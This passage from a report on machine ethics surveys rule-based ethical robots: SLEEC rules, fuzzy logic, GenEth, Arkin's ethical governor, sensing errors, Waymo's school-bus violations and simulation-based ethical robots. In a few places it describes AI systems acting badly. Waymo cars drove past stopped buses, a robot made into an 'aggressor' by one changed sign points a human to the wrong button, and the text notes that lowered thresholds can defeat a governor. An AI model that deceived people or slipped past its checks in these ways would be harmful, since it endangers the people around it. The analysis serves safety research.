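All four experts worked in computing, in areas such as logic, formal verification and software engineering, and all had published on SLEEC rules. The researchers chose them by convenience. The interviews are decent evidence that people who know the notation find the rules clear, but weak evidence that the rules are good for patients, because no nurse, physiotherapist or patient took part. Townsend and colleagues wanted these people involved, and a physiotherapist might well have asked about the strained shoulder.

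### Vague words and degrees of truth

Even a well-reviewed rule contains words whose meaning is unclear in some cases. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this "open texture". His example was a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle or roller skates, and a dictionary won't settle it. Somebody has to decide, usually by thinking about what the rule is for.

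"Undressed" in the curtain rule has the same problem. Some people would consider a user in a nightgown dressed enough, and others would not. A better camera would not help, because the robot may identify exactly what the user is wearing and still be unable to determine whether it counts as undressed.

In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) propose handling such words with fuzzy logic, which lets a statement be true to any degree from 0 (false) to 1 (true). In their version of the curtain rule, the user scores each kind of clothing by how dressed it makes them. A dress scores 1, sleepwear 0.8, trousers or a skirt 0.5, a shirt 0.4 and a hat or socks 0.1. The robot adds up the highest score from each category and counts the user as dressed if the total is at least 0.8. Trousers and a shirt are enough, with a total of 0.9, but trousers alone are not.

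Distress takes more work. The robot classifies the user's age as young, middle-aged or old, and their blood pressure, heart rate and temperature as low, medium or high. A reading near a boundary can belong partly to two classes. Each of the 81 combinations has a rule that assigns a distress level Dᵢ of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The rule's weight wᵢ is the degree to which its least well-matched condition holds. The robot then calculates a weighted average:

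D* = Σ(Dᵢ × wᵢ) / Σwᵢ

If rules for medium distress have a total weight of 0.55 and rules for high distress have a total weight of 0.45, D* is 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.635. Assadi and Inverardi use the same value in their illustration. It is above their threshold of 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains for an undressed user.

The advantage is that users can say what "dressed" means to them, but people still have to choose the scores, the 81 verdicts and both thresholds. The value 0.635 is slightly closer to medium distress (0.5) than to high distress (0.8), yet it counts as high because Assadi and Inverardi put the cut-off where the "high" region begins to dominate their graph. The curtains also have to be either open or closed, so a user at 0.59 gets the opposite treatment from a user at 0.61. The fuzzy version replaces a sharp line in the meaning of a word with a numerical cut-off, which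 people can at least see and argue about. Assadi and Inverardi work through one illustrative case and don't test the scheme on users, so it is also unknown whether D* tracks distress at all; a calm person with a fever, for example, might score quite high.

### Missing cases, contradictions and clauses that never fire

Other failures can occur even if every word is clear. Calinescu and colleagues give two examples from a care robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. Its rules include these:

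- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
- When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call for four minutes.

Suppose somebody falls at noon and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds at 12:01. The smoke rule requires a call by 12:03, but the fall rule forbids one until 12:04. Each rule is reasonable on its own, but no robot can obey both. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute, so that it always ends before the smoke call is due. This makes the rules consistent, though not obviously right. If the alarm sounds ten seconds after the fall, the robot has to wait another fifty seconds before reporting a fire. Ranking the smoke rule above the fall rule would avoid the wait.

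The second example shows a missing case. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the predicate "the person assents" is false and the robot must not call for help. The rule was evidently written for somebody who says no. The repaired rule forbids the call only if the person does not assent and is responsive. To apply it, the robot needs a new ability to ask "Are you okay?" and recognise whether anybody answers.

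Software can find both faults before the robot is built. One tool compares rules in pairs and finds contradictions such as the one over the smoke alarm. Another checks the whole set against a list of things the robot must still be able to do and a list of things that must never happen. This tool can work out consequences that people have overlooked, but it can detect the problem of the unconscious person only if somebody has listed "call for help when a person is unresponsive" as a purpose of the robot. Similarly, De Sanctis and colleagues had to tell their checker that a robot cannot open and close the same door at once.

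Some clauses never take effect. In the table De Sanctis and colleagues published, the rule for starting a session has the robot ask permission to keep the door open, "unless permission was not asked", in which case it does nothing. Read literally, the robot asks for permission only if it has already asked. A patient who wants privacy in a warm room would wait indefinitely, because nothing else in the nine rules makes the robot ask. This is probably a slip for "unless permission was already asked", which is easy to make with three "unless" clauses in a row. The researchers use software to find rules that can never fire, but such software can miss a case like this if it treats "permission was asked" as an outside fact that could be true at any time.

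### Deriving the rule from verdicts on cases

In the SLEEC method, people state a rule and then look for exceptions. In *GenEth* (2014), the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson describe a system that reverses this order. Ethicists first judge particular cases, and a program then works out a principle that fits their verdicts.

In one example, a car's software has to decide whether to take control from the driver. The ethicist scores both options on features such as avoiding a collision, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy, and chooses the better option. The program subtracts the scores of the worse option from those of the better one. Two of the cases went as follows:

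- The driver changes lanes to avoid an object, and the other lane is clear. Taking control scores (1, −1, −1) and leaving the driver alone scores (1, −1, 1). The ethicist prefers to leave the driver alone, so the difference is (0, 0, 2).
- The driver keeps drifting out of the lane on an open road. Taking control scores (1, 1, −1) and leaving the driver alone scores (1, −1, 1). The ethicist prefers to take control, so the difference is (0, 2, −2).

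The program starts with a principle so general that it makes every action preferable to every other. It then raises the minimum difference required on each feature until the reverse of every verdict no longer satisfies the principle. If this also excludes a correct verdict, the program adds an alternative condition to cover it. After these two cases, one action is preferable to another if it is better by at least 1 on staying in lane, or if it is no more than 1 worse on both staying in lane and autonomy. When two verdicts contradict each other, the ethicist has to name a feature that distinguishes the cases or use a finer scale, which is a good way to discover what a disagreement is about.

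The finished driving principle came from six cases and has five conditions, any one of which is enough to make an action preferable. One condition favors an action merely because it is better at staying in lane. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian, while the software would stay in the lane and hit them. The lane condition makes taking control preferable, but another condition, about preventing harm, makes leaving the driver alone preferable, so the principle ranks each option above the other. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that so few cases cannot cover everything and expect further cases to refine the principle, but someone has to think of cases like the swerving driver first.

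Five ethicists tested GenEth by answering 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains: medication reminders, reconsidering a patient's refusal of treatment, search and rescue, and driving. Their answers matched the system's 123 times out of 140, or 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every question. This result is weaker evidence for the system than it looks, partly because one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. Without that person, the figure is 95 out of 112, or 85%. About 60% of the questions were also cases from which the system had derived its principles, so much of the test measured whether other ethicists shared the original verdicts. The most contested domain was the refusal of treatment, where autonomy and welfare conflict most directly.

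The method also depends on the choice of features. Dennis and Fisher observe in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) that researchers have no shared understanding of what makes a suitable feature. A later version of GenEth, which controlled a simulated care robot, weighed the abstract feature "good" alongside "readiness", which is mostly battery charge.

### Can any list of exceptions be enough?

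The philosopher Jonathan Dancy would expect both methods to keep running into cases like these. He defends moral particularism, the view that moral judgment does not depend on general principles. His main argument is that a fact can count in favour of an action in one situation and count for nothing, or even against it, in another. Borrowing a book from somebody is normally a reason to return it to them. If you learn that they stole it from a library, it is no longer a reason to return it to *them*. You could add "unless it was stolen", but other circumstances can cancel the reason too, and further circumstances can cancel those. On this view, no finite list of exceptions captures what is morally relevant.

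The fall rule shows how this might affect a robot. A patient's refusal of help is normally a reason not to call. But a patient with very low blood sugar may refuse because she is confused, and then her refusal is a symptom and a reason to call at once. Because she is responsive, even the repaired rule forbids the robot from calling for a minute.

Townsend and colleagues partly agree with the particularists. They want a list that people can keep extending rather than a complete principle, and they quote the philosopher John Horty on rules that include all their own exceptions: "No satisfactory rule of this form has ever been displayed." Others defend complete principles. Sean McKeever and Mike Ridge, for example, think that moral understanding can consist of a finite set of them.

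Rule writers reply more practically that a robot with one job doesn't need a complete morality. In Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, Anderson and Anderson argue that setting ethical limits for a machine in a narrow domain is far less daunting than finding universal rules. They add that machines should not decide on their own where ethicists disagree. Their example is a small humanoid robot that reminds patients to take medication. A doctor enters how much harm a missed dose could do and how soon. The robot challenges a refusal only if accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would seriously neglect the patient's welfare. It has only a few options, such as reminding the patient again, accepting the refusal or notifying the doctor.

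This reply is strong for Bendel's ladybird-sparing vacuum cleaner, where both the task and the range of relevant reasons are narrow. It is weaker for care robots. Limiting a care robot to a few actions leaves fewer things it can do wrong, but the reasons that make an action wrong can still come from anywhere in the user's life. Opening curtains is a narrow task, for example, but the user may want them open to signal to a neighbour that she is all right, or because she panics in closed rooms.

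The disagreement is partly empirical. A care home could record every case in which staff or residents think the robot followed its rules and still did the wrong thing. If new kinds of exception become rare after a few months, and stay rare when new residents arrive or another home adopts the robot, the local list is working. If every new resident brings new exceptions at about the same rate, that supports Dancy. The support would be stronger if carers agreed that the robot had acted wrongly but could not state any condition that would fix the rule without making it wrong in other cases.

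An easier test is to write the rules from one set of cases and compare them with the judgments of carers and patients on a new set. The judges would also have to agree with one another, because otherwise there is no single verdict for a rule to match. GenEth's test came closest to this, but fewer than half of its questions were new and all the judges were ethicists. The interviews by De Sanctis and colleagues don't establish that exceptions eventually run out. The last expert suggested only minor changes, but the four experts had similar training and could easily have missed the same things, and the rule still didn't handle the patient with the strained shoulder well.

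## Supplying the facts that the rules refer to

A better exercise rule would send the nurse to the patient with the strained shoulder, but only if the robot had a way to detect that the patient's shoulder hurts. Rules test predicates, and software has to determine whether those predicates are true from cameras, microphones, records or conversation before any rule can apply.

### From readings to "true" or "false"

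The tea robot's rule needs the predicate "a person is walking within half a metre". Its range finder may report an object at 48 centimetres, give or take 3, so the object could be on either side of the limit. Its image software gives the object a score for "person", say 0.7 out of 1, and the designers have to choose the score at which the object counts as a person. To tell whether the person is walking, the software compares several images in a row, which takes time and needs another threshold.

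The rule then receives only "true" or "false". With a threshold of 0.8, scores of 0.81 and 0.99 both become "true", so the rule cannot take their difference in certainty into account. The score of 0.7 for the man with the walking frame becomes "false". Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would protect him, but the robot would then also wait for many coat stands. No threshold removes both kinds of error unless the scores for people and for coat stands never overlap.

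If a fact is still wrong when the rule is applied, the later steps do not correct it, and the robot moves on the basis of that error even though the rule was applied correctly.

### The ethical governor for military robots

Ronald Arkin's team at the Georgia Institute of Technology used a separate component for this step. Dennis and Fisher say the team's ethical governor, which dates from 2009, is generally credited as the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine. The team named it after James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine within safe limits. The ethical governor examines any proposal to use lethal force.

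The first half of the governor turns data from the sensors, the mission instructions and outside intelligence into logical statements such as "the target is near a cultural landmark". The team calls this evidential reasoning. The design assumes that the perception software attaches a degree of certainty to everything it recognises. Before each mission, people set the minimum certainty for each kind of object. The governor works out the statements again every time the robot proposes an action.

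The second half applies the rules to these statements. If the robot has not identified the target with enough certainty, the governor withholds force. It then checks the prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and the mission's orders, and vetoes the action if any applies. If none applies, it checks the obligations, because the mission's rules must also require the use of force. Finally, it compares the expected harm to bystanders with the target's military importance, and can still block the action. After a veto, the governor reports to the planning software and the human operator which constraint caused it.

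Missing facts have opposite effects on obligations and prohibitions. An obligation is satisfied only if its predicates are true, so when data is missing, the governor withholds force, which is the safe result. A prohibition also applies only if its predicates are true, so if a hospital is missing from the data, the rule protecting it does not block force. The designers could have required positive evidence that no hospital is nearby, but such evidence is hard to get, and the governor might then veto almost everything.

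The team tested a prototype in simulation. In one scenario, an aircraft came across enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor vetoed the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. This shows that the logic produces the right veto when given the right facts, but not that a robot could recognise a funeral, because, as Dennis and Fisher point out, the scenarios supplied the necessary information from the start. Arkin's team acknowledged that accurate discrimination of targets was "a major assumption" of the research. Much of the later work on ethical robots also avoids the problem, for example by using external systems to track people and robots or by feeding the controller simulated inputs.

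### Who controls the thresholds

Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, argues that the word "governor" in Arkin's "ethical governor" is dangerously misleading. A steam engine's owner wants its governor to work, because an engine that runs too fast can destroy itself. A war robot's designers and operators want the mission to succeed, but the ethical governor exists to stop some missions. Matthias holds that this conflict of interest makes effective control impossible in the form Arkin proposed.

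The best reply is that people often control machines against their operators' wishes, so "impossible" seems too strong. A speed limiter on a lorry slows a haulier down, and it works because the law requires it and inspectors check it. Arkin's design has a modest safeguard of this kind, since changing the stored laws of war requires a special two-key permission. If somebody outside the chain of command held one of the keys, the operator's interests would matter much less.

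But the two-key permission covers the stored laws and not the certainty thresholds, which people set for each mission. An officer under pressure could lower a threshold so that the robot counts more people as identified enemies. The laws would be unchanged, and the records would show that the robot had obeyed them all. An outside inspector would therefore have to check the thresholds and the tests of the perception software as well as the wording of the rules.

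Matthias also objects that the governor treats morality as correcting deviations from a reference action, and so leaves out conscience and dissent. This is true of the governor itself, which can veto only what its constraints describe. It cannot do what a soldier can and refuse an order that no written rule forbids.

### A governor for patients and caregivers

Arkin told Robohub that his team meant the architecture to work outside the military too, such as in health care. Parkinson's disease can take away control of the facial muscles, so that a patient looks blank whatever they feel. Caregivers may then misread the patient and treat them with less respect. Shim and Arkin's *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* describes a robot that listens to the patient and caregiver and steps in when their conversation goes wrong. The military governor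 vetoes its own robot's actions, while this one monitors people and produces actions, such as turning the robot's head to the patient and saying "Let's calm down now."

It has six rules, based on clinical manuals. Shim and Arkin chose them partly because a robot can detect violations systematically, and left subtler signals for later. The simple cues make the sensing easier, but each of them can still be wrong about the person:

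| What the rule is about | What the robot measures | How the predicate could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Shouting | The patient's voice stays well above its average from the first few minutes | A patient who arrives shouting sets a high average |
| Foul language | Offensive words in the recognised speech exceed a set number | The patient is repeating what somebody else said |
| Interrupting | The patient talks over the caregiver, apart from sounds such as "uh-huh" | The patient is helping to finish a sentence |
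| Withdrawal | The patient's voice stays below a set volume for too long | The disease has weakened the patient's voice |
| Leaving early | The seat sensor detects nobody for too long | The patient has stood up to stretch |
| Danger | The situation matches a list of risks, partly from medical records | The risk is new and not on the list |

The time limits prevent some errors. A patient who shifts position may briefly lift their weight off the seat sensor, so the robot waits before it concludes that they have left. It can wait because, as Dennis and Fisher note, it has more time to reason than a robot that must react quickly to prevent an accident. Most of its mistakes are also less serious than a wrong decision about lethal force. Still, a robot that asks a patient with a faint voice why they are not speaking embarrasses the person whose dignity it is supposed to protect.

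The rules use 12 predicates, and only two mention the caregiver. One is true when the patient talks over the caregiver, and the other when the caregiver is at risk. Shim and Arkin want to protect the dignity of both people, but a caregiver could shout at the patient for the whole session without triggering the rule about shouting. The rules have no predicate for a caregiver who shouts, so better microphones would not help.

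One expert in occupational therapy for Parkinson's disease reviewed the rules. The expert wanted safety to come before every other rule, asked for wording that did not blame patients, and recommended using each patient's diagnosis. In a 2017 follow-up, the researchers put the governor on a humanoid robot and recorded several acted situations. The project page *Intervening Ethical Governor* describes showing the videos to people aged 60 or older and interviewing them about the robot's responses, but it doesn't give the results. Researchers can use such a study to learn whether viewers consider an intervention appropriate, but not to measure how often the robot would mistake a weak voice for silence in a real session.

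### Easy and hard predicates

Distance and speed are the easiest predicates to evaluate, because a sensor measures them almost directly and a tester can check the answer with a tape measure and a stopwatch. Classifying an object as a person, a hedgehog or a bus is harder because it requires trained software, but people nearly always agree on the right answer, so engineers can collect labelled photos and count the mistakes. Predicates about what a person is doing, such as "the patient has stopped exercising", are harder still, because the software has to follow events over time and somebody has to decide how long a pause can last before it counts as stopping.

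Some predicates depend on facts that a camera can't detect. "A resident ordered this drink" is true because of an earlier conversation, and "this building is a cultural landmark" is true because of its history and use. The robot has to look these facts up in records, so its answer may be wrong if the records are inaccurate or incomplete.

Distress, consent and intention are the hardest facts for a robot to establish. Distress has no single outward sign, and somebody with facial masking may not show the most familiar one, a change of expression. Speech software can recognise the word "yes", but whether it counts as consent depends on what the person understood and whether they felt free to refuse. Intention concerns something that has not happened yet, and people can hide their intentions or change them. For all three, testers also lack a reliable answer to compare with the robot's, because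 the person they ask may be embarrassed, confused or unsure.

A robot can also sometimes ask people for the facts it needs. Dennis and Fisher give the example of a home-support robot that could confirm that its owner, who smokes, knows the dangers, and then not interfere. A few questions can establish this better than any amount of observation. They also work better than a simulation, which can predict a collision but not a loss of autonomy. Designers can also have a person enter the fact, as the doctor does for the medication robot, but the robot then depends on the doctor being right and keeping the entry up to date.

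### How small error rates add up

Even easy predicates cause trouble in large numbers. Suppose a decision depends on 20 predicates, each of them right 99% of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that all 20 are right is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

So the robot applies its rules to at least one wrong fact in about 18 out of 100 decisions. To get all 20 predicates right in 99% of decisions, the designers would need each one to be right about 99.95% of the time, which means cutting its error rate to a twentieth of the current rate.

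Real errors are rarely independent, since one dirty lens can make several predicates wrong at once. However the errors are distributed, the chance that all 20 predicates are right must lie between 80%, if no two errors coincide, and 99%, if they always do. Errors that coincide affect fewer decisions, but checking one predicate against another does not catch them. A wrong predicate does not always change the action. If the tea robot gets the resident's name wrong, it should still wait for the man in the corridor.

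Rare conditions create a different problem. Suppose a care robot checks whether somebody has fallen, and this is true in one check out of 1,000. The detector has a sensitivity of 99%, meaning that it notices 99% of real falls, and it raises a false alarm in 1% of the checks without a fall. In 100,000 checks there are 100 falls, and the detector notices 99 of them. The other 99,900 checks produce 999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

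99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 0.09.

If the rule is "when a person has fallen, call the nurse", the nurse makes about ten pointless trips for each useful one and may well start to ignore the calls. This happens because only 0.1% of these checks involve a fall. If half of them did, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be real. You can't see this problem from the detector's overall accuracy, which is 99%. A detector that never raised an alarm would be more accurate, at 99.9%, but would miss every fall.

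A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. If it has the same error rates as the first, requiring both to agree raises the share of alarms that are real from 9% to about 91%, while the share of falls missed rises from 1% to about 2%. Another image from the same camera is a poor second check, because a coat that looked like a body in the first image will still look like one in the next. Asking "Are you okay?" and listening for an answer is much better.

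How many false alarms a designer can accept depends on what the rule makes the machine do in response. A false alarm in Bendel's vacuum cleaner leaves only a few crumbs on the floor, but a car that brakes hard for ten shadows for every pedestrian it avoids could cause a crash behind it.

### Driverless cars and stopped school buses

Waymo's cars have repeatedly broken a Texas law that requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped. They did so even though the rule is very clear and the signals, flashing red lights and an arm that swings out from the side of the bus, seem fairly easy to detect.

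In October 2025 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, which cites a media report of an incident in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The cars had stopped, or were stopping, and then drove on too early. Their software is also designed to keep them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. After an August 2025 release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do, it sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car on to clear the way.

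In these cases, the car first responded correctly to the bus. The faulty predicate, "this car is blocking a priority vehicle", isn't part of the law on school buses. It belonged to another requirement, which then overrode the school bus rule. A rule's reliability therefore also depends on the predicates of every other rule that can override it, and a test of how well the car recognises stop arms could have missed this fault.

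The recall covered 3,067 cars. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. It updated all the cars between November 5 and 17 so that they no longer prioritize getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. This makes the false prediction harmless at a school bus, even if a car still makes it.

On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus for a different reason. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. The car applied the rule correctly to the false information the worker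 had given it.

Human drivers did no better that morning, since the other five vehicles that passed the bus were ordinary cars. But the remote worker's answer was meant to be a second check, and it replaced the car's caution instead of adding to it. A safer design would keep the car stopped until both its own software and the remote worker found that the signals were off. The car would then wait unnecessarily whenever either of them wrongly found that the signals were on, and many cars waiting at once can block traffic, as they did during the San Francisco power cut.

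The regulator is now examining whether the recall worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the new inquiry, opened in November 2026, covers 2,895 cars and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished the update. Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

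These figures are good evidence that the update did not end the problem, but we can't calculate an error rate from them because nobody has published how many stopped school buses the cars met. Twenty-five failures would be alarming if the cars had met 250 buses, but would probably compare well with human drivers if they had met 250,000. Waymo replies that it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*. That is encouraging, but somebody has to notice a violation before a citation can be issued, and schools close for the summer.

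The Austin school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at the times when students usually travel to and from school, a remedy that did not depend on better perception. Tanya Topka, who directs the regulator's defects office, wrote to the company to ask whether it had done so or planned to. With that restriction, the cars would have met far fewer loading buses, but Waymo would have had no service during some of the busiest hours of the day.

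## Predicting what each action will lead to

Waymo's school-bus fault began in software that predicts what other road users will do. No sensor can measure whether a waiting car is about to get in a bus's way, because that depends on the next few seconds. Most rules about harm also depend on the future. A robot can use a speedometer to check whether it is breaking a speed limit, but it has to predict whether driving on will injure somebody, because it must decide before it can observe the outcome.

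Designers can sometimes replace the forecast with a safety margin. The tea robot could stop whenever a person is within half a metre. But if the robot and the man approach each other at one metre per second each, they cover that half metre in a quarter of a second, which may be less time than the robot needs to brake. To choose a wide enough margin, the designer has to make one forecast in advance, for the worst case, based on how fast people move and how quickly the robot stops.

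Weld and Etzioni's software agent didn't need a simulation either, because its programmers had listed the effects of every action and nothing else changed its world. In a corridor, the outcome of driving on also depends on what the man does, so the robot has to predict his movements along with its own for every action it might take.

### A robot that simulates its next move

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, describe a robot that makes these predictions with a consequence engine, which simulates each possible action and passes the predicted outcomes to an ethical rule. Their example involves a robot, a person and a hole in the ground. The person is heading for the hole, and the robot has four possible actions. Each outcome gets a danger score from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), with 4 for a low-speed collision:

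| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot collides with the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |

The robot then applies an if-then rule. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it chooses the action that is least dangerous for the person.

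Here the person's scores are 10, 10, 4 and 10. They differ, so the "otherwise" part applies, and "ahead right" has the lowest score. The robot drives into the person's path and accepts a minor collision because the alternative is to let the person fall. A robot that considered only its own safety would have turned left or stood still.

The table has a row for standing still, so the robot treats doing nothing as an action with consequences. This lets it follow the part of Asimov's First Law that forbids allowing harm through inaction, which Weld and Etzioni's agent did not attempt to do. This duty is manageable because the robot has only one person to protect from one hazard.

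The rule is crude because it ignores the robot's own score whenever the person's scores differ at all. Suppose one action would leave the person at 0 and the robot at 10, and another would leave the person at 1 and the robot at 0. The robot would wreck itself to spare the person a trivial risk. That may be acceptable for a cheap robot, but not for a car carrying passengers.

### Thirty actions in half a second

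The researchers tried the engine on an e-puck, a small wheeled robot, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. The hole was 60 centimetres square and existed only in software. Every half second, the engine started afresh from the latest positions. The simulator ran at about 600 times real time, so each half second allowed

600 × 0.5 = 300 seconds of simulated time.

Each simulation looked 10 seconds ahead, which left room for

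300 ÷ 10 = 30 actions.

Each action meant driving to a particular point. The researchers laid a six-by-five grid of points over one square metre around the hole and the robot's goal, because a grid over the whole arena would have required too much computation. With so many actions, they replaced the hand-written scores with a formula that favoured points nearer the goal. When the simulation showed another robot in danger, a stronger term in the formula favoured points nearer that robot.

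In the first trial, the robot was alone and the direct route to its goal led into the hole. It avoided the hole every time.

For the second trial, the researchers added another e-puck, called H, to stand in for a person. H drove straight towards the hole, which it could not detect, but it turned away from obstacles. The first robot drove as before until its engine predicted that H would fall in. It then drove into H's path, H swerved and missed the hole, and the robot continued to its goal. It rescued H in every run.

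The rescue depends on H swerving, which the engine could predict because the researchers had programmed H to do so. A person might instead walk around the robot and into the hole.

In the third trial, H and another stand-in, H2, started at the same distance from the hole and headed for it. The robot rescued neither of them in 14 of the 33 runs, one in 16 and both in three, so it rescued at least one in about 58% of runs.

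In one reported run, the robot tried to reach both H and H2 and was too late to save either. They were in equal danger, so the engine gave neither priority. It also started afresh every half second, so nothing kept the robot heading for the one it had set out to save.

Noise helped in other runs. The robots never started at exactly the same place and moment, so the engine sometimes detected one danger slightly before the other. The robot went to that one first and, if it had time, made the second rescue as well.

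Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for breaking ties, but they decided not to because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. That is a good reason for engineers not to decide alone between saving a child and saving an adult. It is less convincing for two identical robots, since nearly everybody would rather save either one than neither. If the robot had picked one at random and stuck to its choice, it would probably have dithered much less, without anyone having to judge whose life matters more.

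### What the experiment held fixed

The trials show that a simple robot can forecast harm and act on the forecast in real time. But the researchers had removed most of the things that make forecasting difficult:

- They programmed the model of the world into the simulator in advance. If somebody had put a chair in the arena, it would have been missing from every forecast.
- An external tracking system supplied the robots' positions, so the robot did not have to find or recognise H.
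- The simulator and the engine ran on a laptop connected by Wi-Fi, because the simulator needed more computing power than the robot had.
- The robot chose from the same short list of actions in every experiment.
- The engine assumed that H would keep going in a straight line at its current speed.

The last assumption was slightly wrong even for H, which did not drive perfectly straight. The error mattered little because the engine received new positions twice a second and H moved at about 7 centimetres per second, or 3.5 centimetres between updates. A visitor who walks at 1.4 metres per second covers 70 centimetres between updates and 14 metres during the ten-second forecast. Few people in a care home walk that far without turning, stopping or meeting somebody.

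### A humanoid that also takes orders

In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) repeated the idea with two NAO robots, humanoids about 60 centimetres tall. One was the helper and the other played the human. The arena had two tables, one of which the researchers had designated as dangerous. The "human" turned its head towards the table it was walking to, and the helper used this to infer its goal. The helper then simulated up to five alternatives: walking to either table or to one of three points on the human's predicted path. It discarded any point that the human would reach first.

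The human's safety score S depends on d, its predicted final distance in metres from the dangerous table:

S = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

S is about 0.08 at the table, 0.5 at 25 centimetres and 0.92 at half a metre. If S is 0.75 or lower, meaning the human would end up within about 36 centimetres of the table, the helper considers only the human's safety. If S is higher, the helper considers its own safety and whether it is following the human's orders.

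The researchers ran four experiments to test whether the helper would follow Asimov's ranking:

1. The human stood still and gave no order. The helper had the dangerous table as its goal, but went to the safe one.
2. The human ordered the helper to go to the dangerous table, and it went.
3. The human walked towards the dangerous table. The helper approached the danger itself to block the way.
4. The human walked towards the dangerous table after ordering the helper to go to the other one. The helper stopped the human first and then carried out the order.

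The helper succeeded partly because it was faster. It walked at up to 8 centimetres per second and the human at up to 3. If the human had been much faster, the helper would have discarded every point on the human's path as unreachable.

Vanderelst and Winfield also dealt with one cause of dithering, small measurement errors that could make the helper change direction every second. The helper switches to the best alternative only if it scores at least 0.2 higher than the next best. But if two people were in equal danger, neither rescue would win by that margin, and the program would impose neither.

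They argue that a robot needs to consider only a few alternatives, and cite a study in which people seemed to weigh no more than two or three strategies at a time. But people use long experience to decide which strategies to consider. In this experiment, the programmers knew that blocking the path would work, so they put points on the path in the robot's list of alternatives. A robot cannot choose a rescue that is missing from its list, however accurate its forecasts are.

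### From helper to aggressor

A robot that can predict what will harm someone can also use that prediction to harm them. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) demonstrated this in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* with a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. Two marked places on the floor served as buttons, and the researchers told the robot, a NAO, which was correct. They did not tell the "human", which was another NAO. The robot could do nothing, walk to either button or point to either button, and it predicted that the human would go wherever it pointed.

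The program calculates one value for the human, q_h, and one for the robot, q_e. Each is higher the further that individual ends up from the wrong button. A single line of code then determines how much the robot values an action. The preprint of the paper, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), gives three versions of that line:

| Robot | Value of an action | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Helper | q_h | Points to the correct button if the human heads for the wrong one |
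| Competitor | q_e | Walks to the correct button itself, even if it blocks the human |
| Aggressor | −q_h | Points to the wrong button if the human heads for the correct one |

The rest of the code was identical. The aggressor never goes to the correct button itself, so it gains nothing when the human loses.

The researchers call the result "hardly surprising", since a minus sign reverses any ranking. They worry that the change could be made by a dishonest manufacturer, a user or engineer with access to the settings, or a hacker who reaches a whole fleet of driverless cars. They argue that an ethical robot is especially vulnerable because a small number of rules direct its behaviour, and they seriously doubt that designers should put ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots.

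That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports, because the damage depends on how much the ethical component controls. The ethical component in the shell game could impose its own actions. Arkin's ethical governor can only veto what other software proposes, so a reversed governor would let bad proposals through but could not generate any itself. Physical limits would also remain, so a reversed tea robot might drive at people, but the lid on the cup would still be locked.

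### Why looking further ahead is expensive

In half a second, the e-puck's engine can simulate 300 seconds, enough to test 30 actions of one step each. If a rescue takes two steps, such as pushing a chair aside and then blocking the way, 30 choices at each step give 30 × 30 = 900 plans. Even if each plan needs only 10 simulated seconds, testing them all would take 9,000 simulated seconds, or 15 seconds of real time. In the run that Winfield and colleagues illustrate, the robot had intercepted H after 5.6 seconds.

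With three steps there are 27,000 plans, and the engine would need seven and a half minutes to check them all. Computers have become much faster since 2014, but every extra step multiplies the work by 30, so a computer a thousand times as fast could look only two steps further ahead in the same time. If other people can also do several different things at each step, the number of cases multiplies again.

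Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, studies this growth in general. He starts with a generous assumption, an "oracle" that instantly gives the moral value of any plan, so that the machine only has to compare plans. If no plan uses the same action twice, the number of plans to compare grows like this:

| What the machine has to find | Growth with n actions | Number for 30 actions |
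|---|---|---|
| The best single action | n | 30 |
| The best plan of one or two actions, in order | n² | 900 |
| The best combination of any size, ignoring order | 2ⁿ − 1 | About 1.07 billion |
| The best plan of any length, in order | About 2.7 × n! | About 7 × 10³² |

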